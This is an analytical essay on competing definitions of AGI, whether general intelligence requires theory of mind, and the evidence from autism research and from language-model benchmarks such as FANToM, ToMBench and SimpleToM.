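Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is capable of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of learning useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. The new term drops the word "general" but still requires the four choices. "Exceed humans" doesn't specify which humans, and "useful" is left undefined. The target is also harder to reach than most versions of AGI, since it requires beating people at everything they can do.

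They expect specialised systems to win anyway, and say that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. That was a reasonable prediction in February 2026, but by autumn general language models were ahead of specialised software on Playground's robot benchmarks.

### Grading the definitions

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones (June 2026) proposes grading definitions by how well they could settle a dispute. A good one would provide a clear test, require breadth, say whether the system must act autonomously, specify a standard of comparison and keep the same meaning over time. Aguilera Briones gives these grades:

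| Definition | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Morris and colleagues | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

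A separate audit records who wrote each definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change the rules. Aguilera Briones thinks the public should know about financial interests, but does not treat them as proof that a definition is wrong.

The paper then considers a common claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. If "many" is enough, the claim may well be true. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare systems with a well-educated adult, but they require a match in every domain, which the systems of 2025 did not achieve. The claim sounds strong because it uses the name of this stricter standard, AGI, for an easier test.

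Aguilera Briones chose and graded the definitions alone, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other graders would agree. At least one grade looks generous, since the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues gets "high" for having a clear test even though they accept that different people could reach different totals for the same system. The grades also depend on what the definition is used for. A regulator who wants an early warning might prefer a definition that raises some false alarms, but those false alarms would be a fault if the definition were used to settle a contract.

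The table still counts against the most sweeping scepticism. No definition gets full marks, but some are much better than others, and several of the weaknesses could be fixed. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues could improve their definition's grade for autonomy by stating whether a system may wait for instructions.

### Vague boundaries and clear cases

AGI has clear cases even if its boundary is vague, just as noon is clearly day and midnight is clearly night, though nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night. Deep Blue is not AGI under any of these definitions. A single machine that did every intellectual and physical task as reliably as the best human specialist, and learned new ones as quickly, would be AGI under practically all of them.

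A sceptic could reply that night depends only on how dark it is, whereas AGI depends on several different things. *Definitional alignment* makes this point about the definitions from Morris, Hendrycks and Chollet, which it describes as three quantities, "not three estimates of one quantity". But health also depends on many things, including eyesight, blood pressure and mood, with no agreed way to add them up. Doctors can still recognise a very sick patient, because nobody has to choose between reasonable measures when they all give the same answer.

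The choice matters when the measures conflict, as they do now. In a passage quoted by gus1365199 in *Summits and Goalposts*, Toner writes that the best current systems are inside the "fuzzy conceptual cloud" of AGI, because they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. She thinks the term was useful when such systems were far off, much as "towards the mountains" is a useful direction until one is among them. Nobody can now answer "Is this AGI?" without first picking a definition, but it is still possible to answer a more specific question, such as whether a system can do a bookkeeper's job. A forecaster can also give two dates, one for when a system will first meet any reasonable definition and one for when a system will have met them all.

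### Corrected tests and moved goalposts

Béchard complains in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* that people constantly move the targets for AGI. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) gives two of his examples. GPT-4 got a top score on the US bar exam, and in 2025 GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, an achievement that "barely made the news".

There were good reasons to stop relying on both tests. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things that a lawyer needs to do. Mitchell points out that we can't assume this of a machine with the same score, partly because it may be repeating its training data. The Turing test was supposed to detect humanlike thought, but Narayanan and Kapoor observe that developers can build systems that pass such tests without thinking like humans. *Summits and Goalposts* compares these cases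 to a climber reaching a false summit and seeing a higher peak behind it, because the goal hadn't changed and was only farther away than it had looked.

But people have also changed the standard just because a machine met it. Musser writes that after each advance, including chess, Go and chatbots, the field redrew the boundary between machines and humans to keep them apart. Anyone who calls an ability essential to intelligence, then drops that requirement once a machine has it, should explain what the test missed. That explanation is more convincing if critics gave it before the machine passed. It should also apply to people, so anyone who says that a system isn't intelligent because it looks things up should be willing to say the same of a lawyer who does.

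Replacing a saturated benchmark is a different case, because the old result still shows what it did before. *Definitional alignment* approves of how ARC Prize replaced its first set of puzzles, because ARC Prize announced the change and applied it only to future results. The drawback was that nobody could directly compare scores on the two versions.

Definitions of AGI have also become easier to meet. Many, for example, no longer include physical tasks. Musser reports that leading AI companies now want to remove the boundary that the field used to defend.

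### Proposals to drop or replace the term

Narayanan and Kapoor think people should stop treating AGI as a milestone. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw only marginal improvements. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company's announcement of AGI should not change what businesses or governments do. They say the economic effects will take decades, and the danger from an AI depends on both its abilities and how much power people give it.

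Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government can learn very little from an announcement alone. But the claim that AGI will have no sudden effects is a prediction, and it could be wrong however AGI is defined. They also want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, so they do think some thresholds are worth watching.

Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, said in February 2026 that AGI may not be the next big breakthrough, because AI's abilities are so uneven. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) quotes his warning that AI might already have dangerous capabilities and that scientists should evaluate them carefully. For example, a system could help design a weapon long before it could run a shop. Bengio had co-written Hendrycks and colleagues' definition four months earlier, but his position is compatible with that paper, which also recommends looking at the whole profile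 of abilities.

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term is vague because vagueness suits the people raising money for AGI, and that definitions mostly serve the economic interests of whoever offers them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". These commercial motives are a good reason to distrust a company's announcement about its own product, but they don't show that a careful definition is impossible, since a term can be meaningful even when companies use it misleadingly.

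Several writers have suggested other terms. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that pursuing AGI directly is premature and proposes a stage between narrow AI and AGI. Toner suggests "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" or, for a single word, "superintelligence". In *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a commenter who shared her essay objected that superintelligence may not be far off in some domains either. If so, that word will soon be as hard to apply as "AGI" is now. Holden Karnofsky's phrase, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", should stay useful for longer because it names one kind of work. A tester would still have to decide how much human help to allow, but would not need a list of every task people can do.

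## Whether general intelligence requires theory of mind

A short argument suggests that AGI requires theory of mind:

1. An AGI can do any intellectual task that people can do.
2. Teaching, negotiating and spotting a lie are intellectual tasks that people do.
3. Doing these tasks well requires predicting what other people believe and want.
4. So an AGI can predict what other people believe and want.

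The first step is the common definition of AGI. Changing "any" to "most" in that definition weakens the argument, because a system could then be bad at exactly these tasks and still qualify as AGI.

The third step is plausible for each example. A pupil who adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5 has probably added the tops and then the bottoms. A teacher who sees this can predict that the pupil will get 2/7 for 1/3 + 1/4, and can correct the mistaken rule instead of just the answer. A liar and an honest person who is wrong may say the same false sentence and differ only in what they believe.

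Some social tasks depend less on theory of mind than they seem to. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that people use theory of mind only in some situations. An arrow can direct people's attention as well as another person's gaze does, so following a gaze may not involve thinking about minds. Thinking too much about the other side can even hurt a negotiator. But the argument that general intelligence needs theory of mind requires only one human task that depends on understanding other people's beliefs, and teaching fractions seems to be one.

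A larger objection is that even if an AGI must predict people, it might do so without theory of mind, that is, without attributing mental states to them.

### Whether any method of prediction will do

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) separates three claims that people make when they say a language model "has" theory of mind. The weakest is that the model gives the same answers as people about what others think. A stronger claim is that it reaches those answers by the same computation. The strongest adds that this computation works like a theory, in that it represents how mental states cause actions and uses this to infer mental states from actions.

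Psychologists have not settled how people work out what others are thinking. People may apply a theory of how minds work, imagine what they themselves would do in the other person's place, or read mental states directly from visible cues. If an AGI had to use the human method, nobody could yet say exactly what that would require.

But passing one test is too weak a requirement. In the mirror test, a child or animal with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching the dot after seeing its reflection. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it senses a red dot, so that it passes without recognising itself.

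Such tricks are harder to use when the tasks vary. Suppose each of three people may or may not know each of ten facts. That makes about a billion combinations (2³⁰), too many to write a rule for each. A system can cope by keeping 30 notes on who knows what, but these are already a simple record of other people's knowledge.

A mathematical result supports this reasoning. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. An observer could extract this model from the agent's choices, and the model must become more accurate as the agent improves or its goals become more complex. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent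 can only partly observe. Here the limit on the model's error shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*, where *n* is how many steps ahead the agent has to reason. Going from 10 steps to 100 cuts the limit to a fifth.

These theorems cover environments in general, but an environment that includes people is hard to predict without predicting the people, whose beliefs are hidden. A model of such an environment might still work without any separate component that resembles a belief or a desire.

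Muchovej, Royka and colleagues offer a useful middle position in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026). They require a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, but it doesn't have to resemble the human one. It has to meet three conditions:

- **Coherence.** The model combines beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way. For example, someone will cross a room for a basket of fruit only if they think the nearer box holds nothing they like.
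- **Abstractness.** The same principles work when the details change. A person choosing between a film in 5 minutes and one in 90 faces the same kind of choice as the person with the fruit.
- **Consistency.** Predictions and explanations agree. If the model infers from someone's choice of film that they like romances, it should also predict that a person with that taste and the same beliefs would make that choice.

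A system that fails the second condition, as GPT-4o did, will probably get some unfamiliar social situations wrong. An AGI that could handle the full range of social situations that humans can would therefore need something close to such a model, whatever form it took.

It would also have to act on its predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the ability to predict another agent's mental states or behaviour from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's behaviour in response. A teacher who identifies a pupil's mistake but then repeats the same lesson has only the first ability.

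### The weight of theory of mind in each definition

| Definition | Place of theory of mind | Cost of failing at it |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2 points out of 100 | A score of at most 98%, so the system is not AGI |
| Burnell and colleagues | Part of social cognition, one of ten faculties | Probably a low score for that faculty |
| Chollet | Not named | Less credit for any social tasks in the chosen range |
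| OpenAI's Charter | Not named | Worse performance in jobs that depend on it |

Hendrycks and colleagues give theory of mind only 2 of the 100 points in their AGI score, but they reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, so by their definition theory of mind is as necessary as mathematics. To earn the 2 points, a system must at least match the human scores on two benchmarks, 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench. In one of their examples, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know that.

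A system without theory of mind would probably lose more than 2 points. Hendrycks and colleagues also test empathy under common sense and recognizing facial emotions under vision. Their memory tests include questions about the motives of characters in stories and films, and a system that couldn't understand those motives would have trouble recalling them two days later.

Burnell and colleagues divide social cognition into reading social cues, theory of mind, and social skills such as cooperation and negotiation. They would count a score below the human median for the whole faculty as a significant weakness, but they leave open how to combine the tests within a faculty. With a simple average, a system with poor theory of mind might still reach the median by being excellent at reading faces and following etiquette. A score below the median also wouldn't show that a system lacks theory of mind,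 since half of the people in the sample score below it and they don't lack theory of mind.

Both groups judge what a system can do, so neither requires any particular mechanism. Burnell and colleagues say this explicitly.

Under Chollet's definition, how much a lack of theory of mind lowers a system's intelligence depends on which tasks the tester includes, but learning to deal with a new colleague is surely within the range of tasks humans can do. The ARC-AGI puzzles barely test this, since a solver doesn't need to work out what anyone believes.

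OpenAI's Charter is the most lenient of the four because it requires only "most" economically valuable work. Suppose a third of all wages came from jobs that nobody can do well without theory of mind, perhaps including teaching, nursing and sales. A system without it could still meet the Charter's definition of AGI by outperforming people at more than three-quarters of the remaining work, even if it couldn't replace a primary school teacher.

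### The social origin of intelligence

A more ambitious view is that human intelligence developed mainly for dealing with other people. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, in *The social function of intellect* (1976), noted that apes solve difficult problems in laboratories but seem to need little reasoning in the wild. He watched gorillas in the Virunga mountains for two months and saw them do little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees use sticks to catch termites, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying others. Animals don't usually evolve abilities far beyond what they need, so the intelligence must have some other use.

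Humphrey argued that apes need intelligence to deal with one another. Young apes learn how to find food by living among older ones, so each animal benefits from keeping the group together, but it also competes with the others for food and mates. Because the others react to what it does, it has to think several moves ahead, like a chess player. If the cleverest animals have the most offspring, each generation faces cleverer rivals than the last, and intelligence keeps rising until its disadvantages outweigh its benefits.

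Humphrey believed that this same social intelligence later produced philosophy and science. As evidence, he pointed to people who treat things as social partners. A gambler who keeps betting on red after losing behaves as though the roulette wheel will eventually give in.

The idea, later associated with the term "Machiavellian intelligence", predicts that species with more complex societies will be more intelligent. Humphrey admitted that wolves seemed less intelligent than this would predict, and orang-utans more intelligent. He also said researchers had no agreed way to measure social complexity or intelligence. He proposed a laboratory test in which the subject's actions would partly change the problem, perhaps with a computer-controlled partner. If he was right, this test of social skill would also measure high-level intelligence.

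Theory of mind may also contribute to general intelligence by helping people learn. Hu and colleagues note that it may support imitation and the evolution of language. People get most of their knowledge from others, so an ability that helps them learn from others would help with almost everything else.

Even if all this is true of people, it doesn't follow that every general intelligence needs theory of mind. Writing developed partly for keeping accounts, but a novelist doesn't need to understand bookkeeping. Humphrey's own comparison to chess also counts against the requirement, because Deep Blue could plan many moves ahead without ever having lived in a group. Machines can also learn from books and recordings that human ancestors did not have.

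*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leaves open whether a machine could have the benefits of theory of mind without the rest of human thought and experience, or whether human biases are part of what makes theory of mind useful. Evolutionary history can't answer that question, but it helps explain why so many human tasks involve other people. Because so many do, a system that lacks theory of mind is harder to call general.

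### Evidence from autism research

Research on autism can be used to argue that general intelligence doesn't require theory of mind. According to the "mindblindness" theory, autistic people have difficulty working out what others think. *Prior Knowledge, Episodic Control and Theory of Mind in Autism* reports that young autistic children do worse on false-belief tasks than non-autistic children who have developmental disabilities and considerably lower general intelligence. If so, the tasks measure something other than general intelligence. The next step in the argument is that if some highly intelligent people fail such tests, a highly intelligent machine could too.

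*Good social skills despite poor theory of mind* (Livingston, Colvert and colleagues, 2018) studied 136 autistic adolescents, who watched animated triangles and described how one was trying to influence the other's thoughts. Of the 82 who scored poorly, 42 showed relatively good social skills to an observer. These 42 had an average IQ of about 95, compared with 86 for the other 40, and did better on tests of planning and self-control. They also reported more anxiety, which may mean that compensating for poor theory of mind takes a lot of effort.

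This is weak evidence of high intelligence without theory of mind. An IQ of 95 is slightly below the general average of 100, though some individuals scored higher. "Poor" meant a score at or below the median of a comparison group without autism, so at least half of that group would also have counted as poor. "Good" social skills meant at or above the median of the autistic participants.

Livingston and colleagues suggest that some autistic people reach the right answer in other ways. For example, a person might consciously follow the rule that someone who says something untrue is probably joking if they are laughing and probably lying if they aren't. The rule often works, but it fails when someone jokes with a straight face. A machine that relied on such rules would need a great many of them to match people in every setting.

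Researchers also dispute the tests. *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test* describes impairments in autistic people on tasks ranging from understanding false beliefs to recognising a faux pas, and considers a theory-of-mind deficit a simple explanation for their social difficulties. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, argue that the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind is poorly supported and harmful. Many autistic people pass the tests, while many deaf children and children with language impairments fail them. The tests rely heavily on language, and in one study vocabulary accounted for nearly three-quarters of the variation in false-belief scores.

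Some of the best-known findings have also failed to replicate. In an early study, 21 autistic participants did much worse than typically developing children at arranging pictures into a story about what a character intended, by about 1.7 standard deviations. Four other teams repeated the experiment, and their combined results showed almost no gap (0.04 standard deviations).

On another test, which asks about characters in short stories, the gap fell from 1.7 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.23 in more than a dozen replications. The smaller gap is probably real, because the usual 95% uncertainty range around it would exclude zero. Gernsbacher and Yergeau point out that their range includes zero, but they use an unusually strict 99.9% range.

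The tests also may not measure a single ability. Across 27 samples, scores on the story test had an average correlation of only 0.09 with scores on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. People's performance may also depend on whom they are trying to understand. *Beyond the Core-Deficit Hypothesis in Developmental Disorders* describes research suggesting that autistic people's apparent difficulties may apply only to understanding people who are not autistic.

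A low score is therefore poor evidence that someone has no theory of mind, and these studies don't identify a highly intelligent person without one. Even if such people exist, the argument would hold only for some definitions of AGI. People can be brilliant without being able to do everything that others can, as with a brilliant mathematician who is bad at negotiating. A machine with the same abilities might meet a definition that requires "most" tasks, but it would fail one that requires them all.

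### What theory of mind does not imply

A machine could have theory of mind without being conscious. To predict that Maxi will look in the wrong cupboard, a system has to keep track of what Maxi saw, but the task doesn't show whether the system experiences anything. Similarly, theory of mind requires only that a system can attribute sadness to someone and predict what they will do. Some people may feel that truly understanding sadness requires having been sad, but that is a stronger requirement.

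Theory of mind doesn't imply goodwill. A swindler needs to know what the victim believes, and a torturer needs to know what the prisoner fears. Burnell and colleagues list cooperation, persuasion and deception as social skills, and note that the last two could be harmful. Humphrey distinguished the ability to work out what others will do from sympathy, by which he meant a tendency to partly adopt another's goals. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite many studies in which theory-of-mind scores did not predict empathy or kind behaviour, although the tests are so unreliable that they might miss a real connection. A company that trained an AI to win negotiations would have reason to improve the AI's understanding of the other side, but not necessarily to make it care about them.

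## Whether current AI systems have theory of mind

Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score includes 2 points for theory of mind, of which GPT-4 received none and GPT-5 received both. But the year before, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) had found in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on four out of five theory of mind tests.

Both findings can be right, because a system earns the 2 points only if it matches people on two particular benchmarks, *ToMBench* and *FANToM*. GPT-4 had scored 75.3% on *ToMBench*, compared with 85.4% for people (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), and at best 26.6% on *FANToM*, compared with 87.5% for people (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023). Strachan and colleagues used different tests, so GPT-4 could match people on most of those and still fall short of them on both benchmarks. GPT-5's full score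 likewise shows only that it passed these two benchmarks. On a third, it did worse than chance at judging whether people had acted reasonably.

### Kosinski's false-belief tasks

The debate began in February 2023, when Stanford researcher Michal Kosinski reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* that language models could pass tests designed for children. The paper used both kinds of false-belief task, one with a mislabelled container and the other with a moved object. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks so that models could not have memorised the answers.

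Each task consisted of eight short scenarios. In one, a character held a false belief, and in three closely matched controls, the character's belief was true. The other four were reversed versions of these. The controls matter because a model could pass every false-belief story with a simple trick, such as always naming the place where the object isn't, but that trick fails when the character knows the truth.

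A model got credit for a task only if it answered all 16 prompts correctly. A model guessing between two answers on each prompt would do this about once in 65,000 tries. A model that answered 98% of prompts correctly would solve only about 72% of the tasks if its mistakes were randomly distributed.

The final version of *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) reports that the oldest of the 11 models solved no tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. The comparison with children is loose because the figures for children came from earlier studies, as Hu and colleagues note, and those children, unlike the models, did not have to get 16 answers in a row right.

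Kosinski suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning to predict words. What people write depends on what they believe and want, so a program that predicts their words well has to model those things. He told PsyPost (2025) that language models are therefore "in essence, models of the human mind".

### The transparent bag

An early draft of Kosinski's paper put GPT-3.5 at the level of nine-year-olds. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested that claim by making small changes to the stories.

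In the original story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag and reads the label, but can't see inside. The model has to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%.

Ullman then changed the bag to transparent plastic but kept the label. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she should believe that the bag contains popcorn despite the label. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

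The model's other answers were inconsistent with this one. When Ullman asked it to complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted to have found the bag, loves eating, its most likely answer was "popcorn", at 58%. In an earlier version of the prompt, an accidental extra space had changed that answer to "chocolate".

Other changes to the story had little effect on the model's answer either:

| Change to the story | Does Sam have reason to believe it's chocolate? | Probability GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" |
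|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | No | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | No | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | No | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | No | 87% |

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but cannot do 213 × 261. It scores over 99% but has probably memorised a table instead of learning to multiply.

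Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks (quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2025). That is a fair point about the sample, but Kosinski's later results support Ullman's view of GPT-3.5. The model had performed at the level of a nine-year-old, but it solved only one task in five when it also had to pass the true-belief controls. The same results count against extending Ullman's conclusion to GPT-4, which usually passed the controls.

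Ullman assumed that these changes would not matter to anyone with theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues later gave similar altered stories to 757 people and to GPT models. The models did badly, as Ullman had found, but the people also failed on half of the alterations. Both may have followed a familiar script or overlooked the physical detail that the container was transparent. In either case, a wrong answer to an altered story does not prove that the person or model lacks theory of mind.

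Kosinski also argued that if the tests are valid, models that pass them have theory of mind, and if those models don't have it, psychologists should reconsider using the tests on children. Ullman replied that a test can be good evidence about a child but poor evidence about a machine, because what a correct answer shows depends on how it was probably reached. A language model may have learned the answer from thousands of stories about moved marbles, which a four-year-old has not read.

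### GPT-4 compared with adults

Strachan and colleagues tested 1,907 people, including about 50 adults on each of the five main tests. They gave each model the tests in 15 separate sessions. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, "strange stories" about things such as lies and misunderstandings, and faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. The table compares each model with the human participants.

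| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Same | Same | Same |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better | Same | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | Same | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

Most of these tests had been public for years, so Strachan and colleagues also wrote new stories with the same logic. GPT-4 did about as well on these, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised the published ones.

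The faux pas results show how a score can mislead. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but it tended to answer that the story did not say what Lisa knew, which is strictly true.

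Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know. GPT-4 got all of these questions right. On the original test, it had been able to infer what Lisa probably believed but had avoided committing to an answer. LLaMA2, the weakest model, had scored best on that test, beating even people, but its score had little to do with understanding Lisa. It was biased towards saying that characters didn't know things, which happened to be the right answer every time.

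### FANToM and ToMBench

The tests so far use short stories, which often include helpful clues such as "he doesn't know what happened". In FANToM, the model reads a conversation among several people and has to work out who heard what. In one of the 256 conversations, Kailey goes to get a coffee while the others discuss Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. She comes back and the conversation continues. The model then has to answer several kinds of question about the same fact:

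- What breed would Kailey think the dog is?
- Who in the conversation knows the breed?
- Does David know it? Does Sally?

The questions all depend on who was present when Linda mentioned the breed, so anyone who has worked that out should answer them all correctly. In June 2023, GPT-4 scored 86 to 90 out of 100 on the yes-or-no questions by themselves. But even when told to reason step by step, it answered every question correctly for only 26.6% of the facts. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test that October, the figure was 14.8%. They call success on some questions about a fact but not others "illusory" theory of mind.

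Kim and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on some of the conversations and tested it on others about different topics. It reached 53.7%, twice GPT-4's best result. A company could therefore raise its model's FANToM score by training for the format, but it would learn little about how the model handles people in other situations.

The human score of 87.5% is imprecise because it is based on only 32 sets of questions, of which computer science students answered 28 correctly. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also had fewer questions to answer in each set, because Kim and colleagues thought it redundant to ask them the yes-or-no ones. Whether a system can earn Hendrycks and colleagues' 2 points, and therefore whether it can be AGI by their definition, depends on these 32 sets.

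ToMBench is broader, with 2,860 multiple-choice questions covering 31 abilities, such as understanding white lies, mixed emotions and attempts at persuasion. Chen and colleagues wrote the questions from scratch so that models could not have seen them. Twenty graduate students provided the human baseline. GPT-4 trailed them by 10 points overall but beat them on false beliefs, so a test of false beliefs alone would have made it look better than the students at theory of mind. Chen and colleagues attribute its success on false beliefs to its training text, which contains many such stories, all following a strict template.

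### Knowing what someone believes and using it

Hendrycks and colleagues use the story of Mary and the mouldy Pringles to ask only whether she is likely to know about the mould. The benchmark *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses the same story but also asks whether Mary will pay for the chips or report the mould and, if she paid for them, whether that was reasonable.

The benchmark has 1,147 stories of this kind, set in shops, hospitals, offices and other everyday places. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. These are the scores for six of the 21 models, with GPT-5 among the later additions:

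| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.6% | 63.0% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that Mary did not know about the mould. But in about a third of the stories it predicted that the character would act as if they knew, and it usually judged the character's ordinary behaviour unreasonable. It did worse at both predicting and judging behaviour than o1-preview, an OpenAI model from a year earlier, so newer models were not reliably better.

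In one example, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control instead of offering to help. When told to think step by step, it listed the snake as a reason for caution but left out that the neighbour couldn't see it. A three-year-old who says that Sally will look in the box makes the same kind of mistake.

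The wording of the last question may partly explain the poor result on it. "Was that reasonable?" could mean "Was it reasonable given what Mary knew?" or "Was it a good idea?", and the answer to the second is no, because the chips were mouldy. The question about what Mary will do next has no such ambiguity. The stories may also make people seem better at the task than they are, because Gu and colleagues kept only those on which three human annotators agreed about every detail, fewer than a third of the original 3,600.

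Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness often improves its predictions and judgments of behaviour. When Gu and colleagues included the awareness question and the model's answer in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judging it. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42.2% on judgments. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made hardly any difference. The models could evidently use the information once it was pointed out to them, but people don't give such reminders in real conversations.

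Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether models fail in these ways because they lack an ability or because they have it but do not use it. They studied three small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, recognised what characters knew in 99.4% of stories but predicted their behaviour in only 28.9%. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2%, and a little extra training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model a solved example also helped it predict behaviour, but lowered its score on judgments from 26.2% to 14.0%. On a harder benchmark about beliefs that change over time, the best method raised the model's score only from 19.7% to 32.6%. The model therefore had much of the ability but not all of it.

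Gu and colleagues had tested the same Llama model on the same stories and reported quite different scores, including 54.6% for judgments. Saxena and colleagues took the model's most probable answer, which may explain some of the difference. A 28-point gap between two teams is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from small differences between models.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

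Predicting what someone will do is still not the same as responding well to it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call prediction *literal* theory of mind and adaptation *functional* theory of mind. They measure the functional kind by regret, which is the reward that the best possible player would have earned minus the reward that the system did earn:

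regret = Σ (*r*\* − *r*), summed over every round

Here *r*\* is the best player's reward in a round and *r* is the system's. In the simplest experiment, a language model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best player always plays paper and earns 1 per round. Someone who plays each move a third of the time averages 0, so their regret averages 1 per round.

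| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple program that counts moves | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

LLaMA-2 correctly predicted that the opponent would play rock again, yet it kept choosing among all three moves almost equally. Game theorists recommend this strategy against an unknown opponent, but it works badly against one who plays rock a hundred times in a row. The model may have been reproducing advice from its training text.

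These models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about the best current ones. GPT-6 Astra, which worked out 55 unfamiliar video games without instructions, would presumably notice that paper keeps winning. But beating an opponent with a fixed habit takes very little theory of mind. A negotiator has to adapt to someone who is also adapting and may be bluffing.

Models have also shown weaknesses in tests where they must act in social situations. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) put GPT-4o-mini in simulated everyday situations and had it choose actions that fit what another character said and meant. It did badly throughout, and about equally badly whether it had to think about someone's belief or about a belief about another belief. If it had been reasoning about beliefs, one would expect beliefs about beliefs to be harder. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then, though, so larger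 models may have done better.

### What happens inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it solves a false-belief task. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this, mainly with the open model Qwen2.5-14B, in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. One of their methods, causal mediation, tests whether a part of the model contributes to its answer by changing that part's activity and checking whether the answer changes.

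They found a group of components in the model's middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. In Maxi's story, these components register that the chocolate is no longer where Maxi thinks it is. The same pattern appeared when the story was about a photograph. If someone photographs the chocolate in the green cupboard and Maxi's mother then moves it, the photograph still shows it in the green cupboard. The pattern also appeared in tasks that used no natural language.

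This mechanism can't be specific to minds, because it works on photographs, which have no beliefs. It is also more than a memorised story about marbles, since it works on material that hardly resembles one. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model has other mechanisms that deal only with beliefs.

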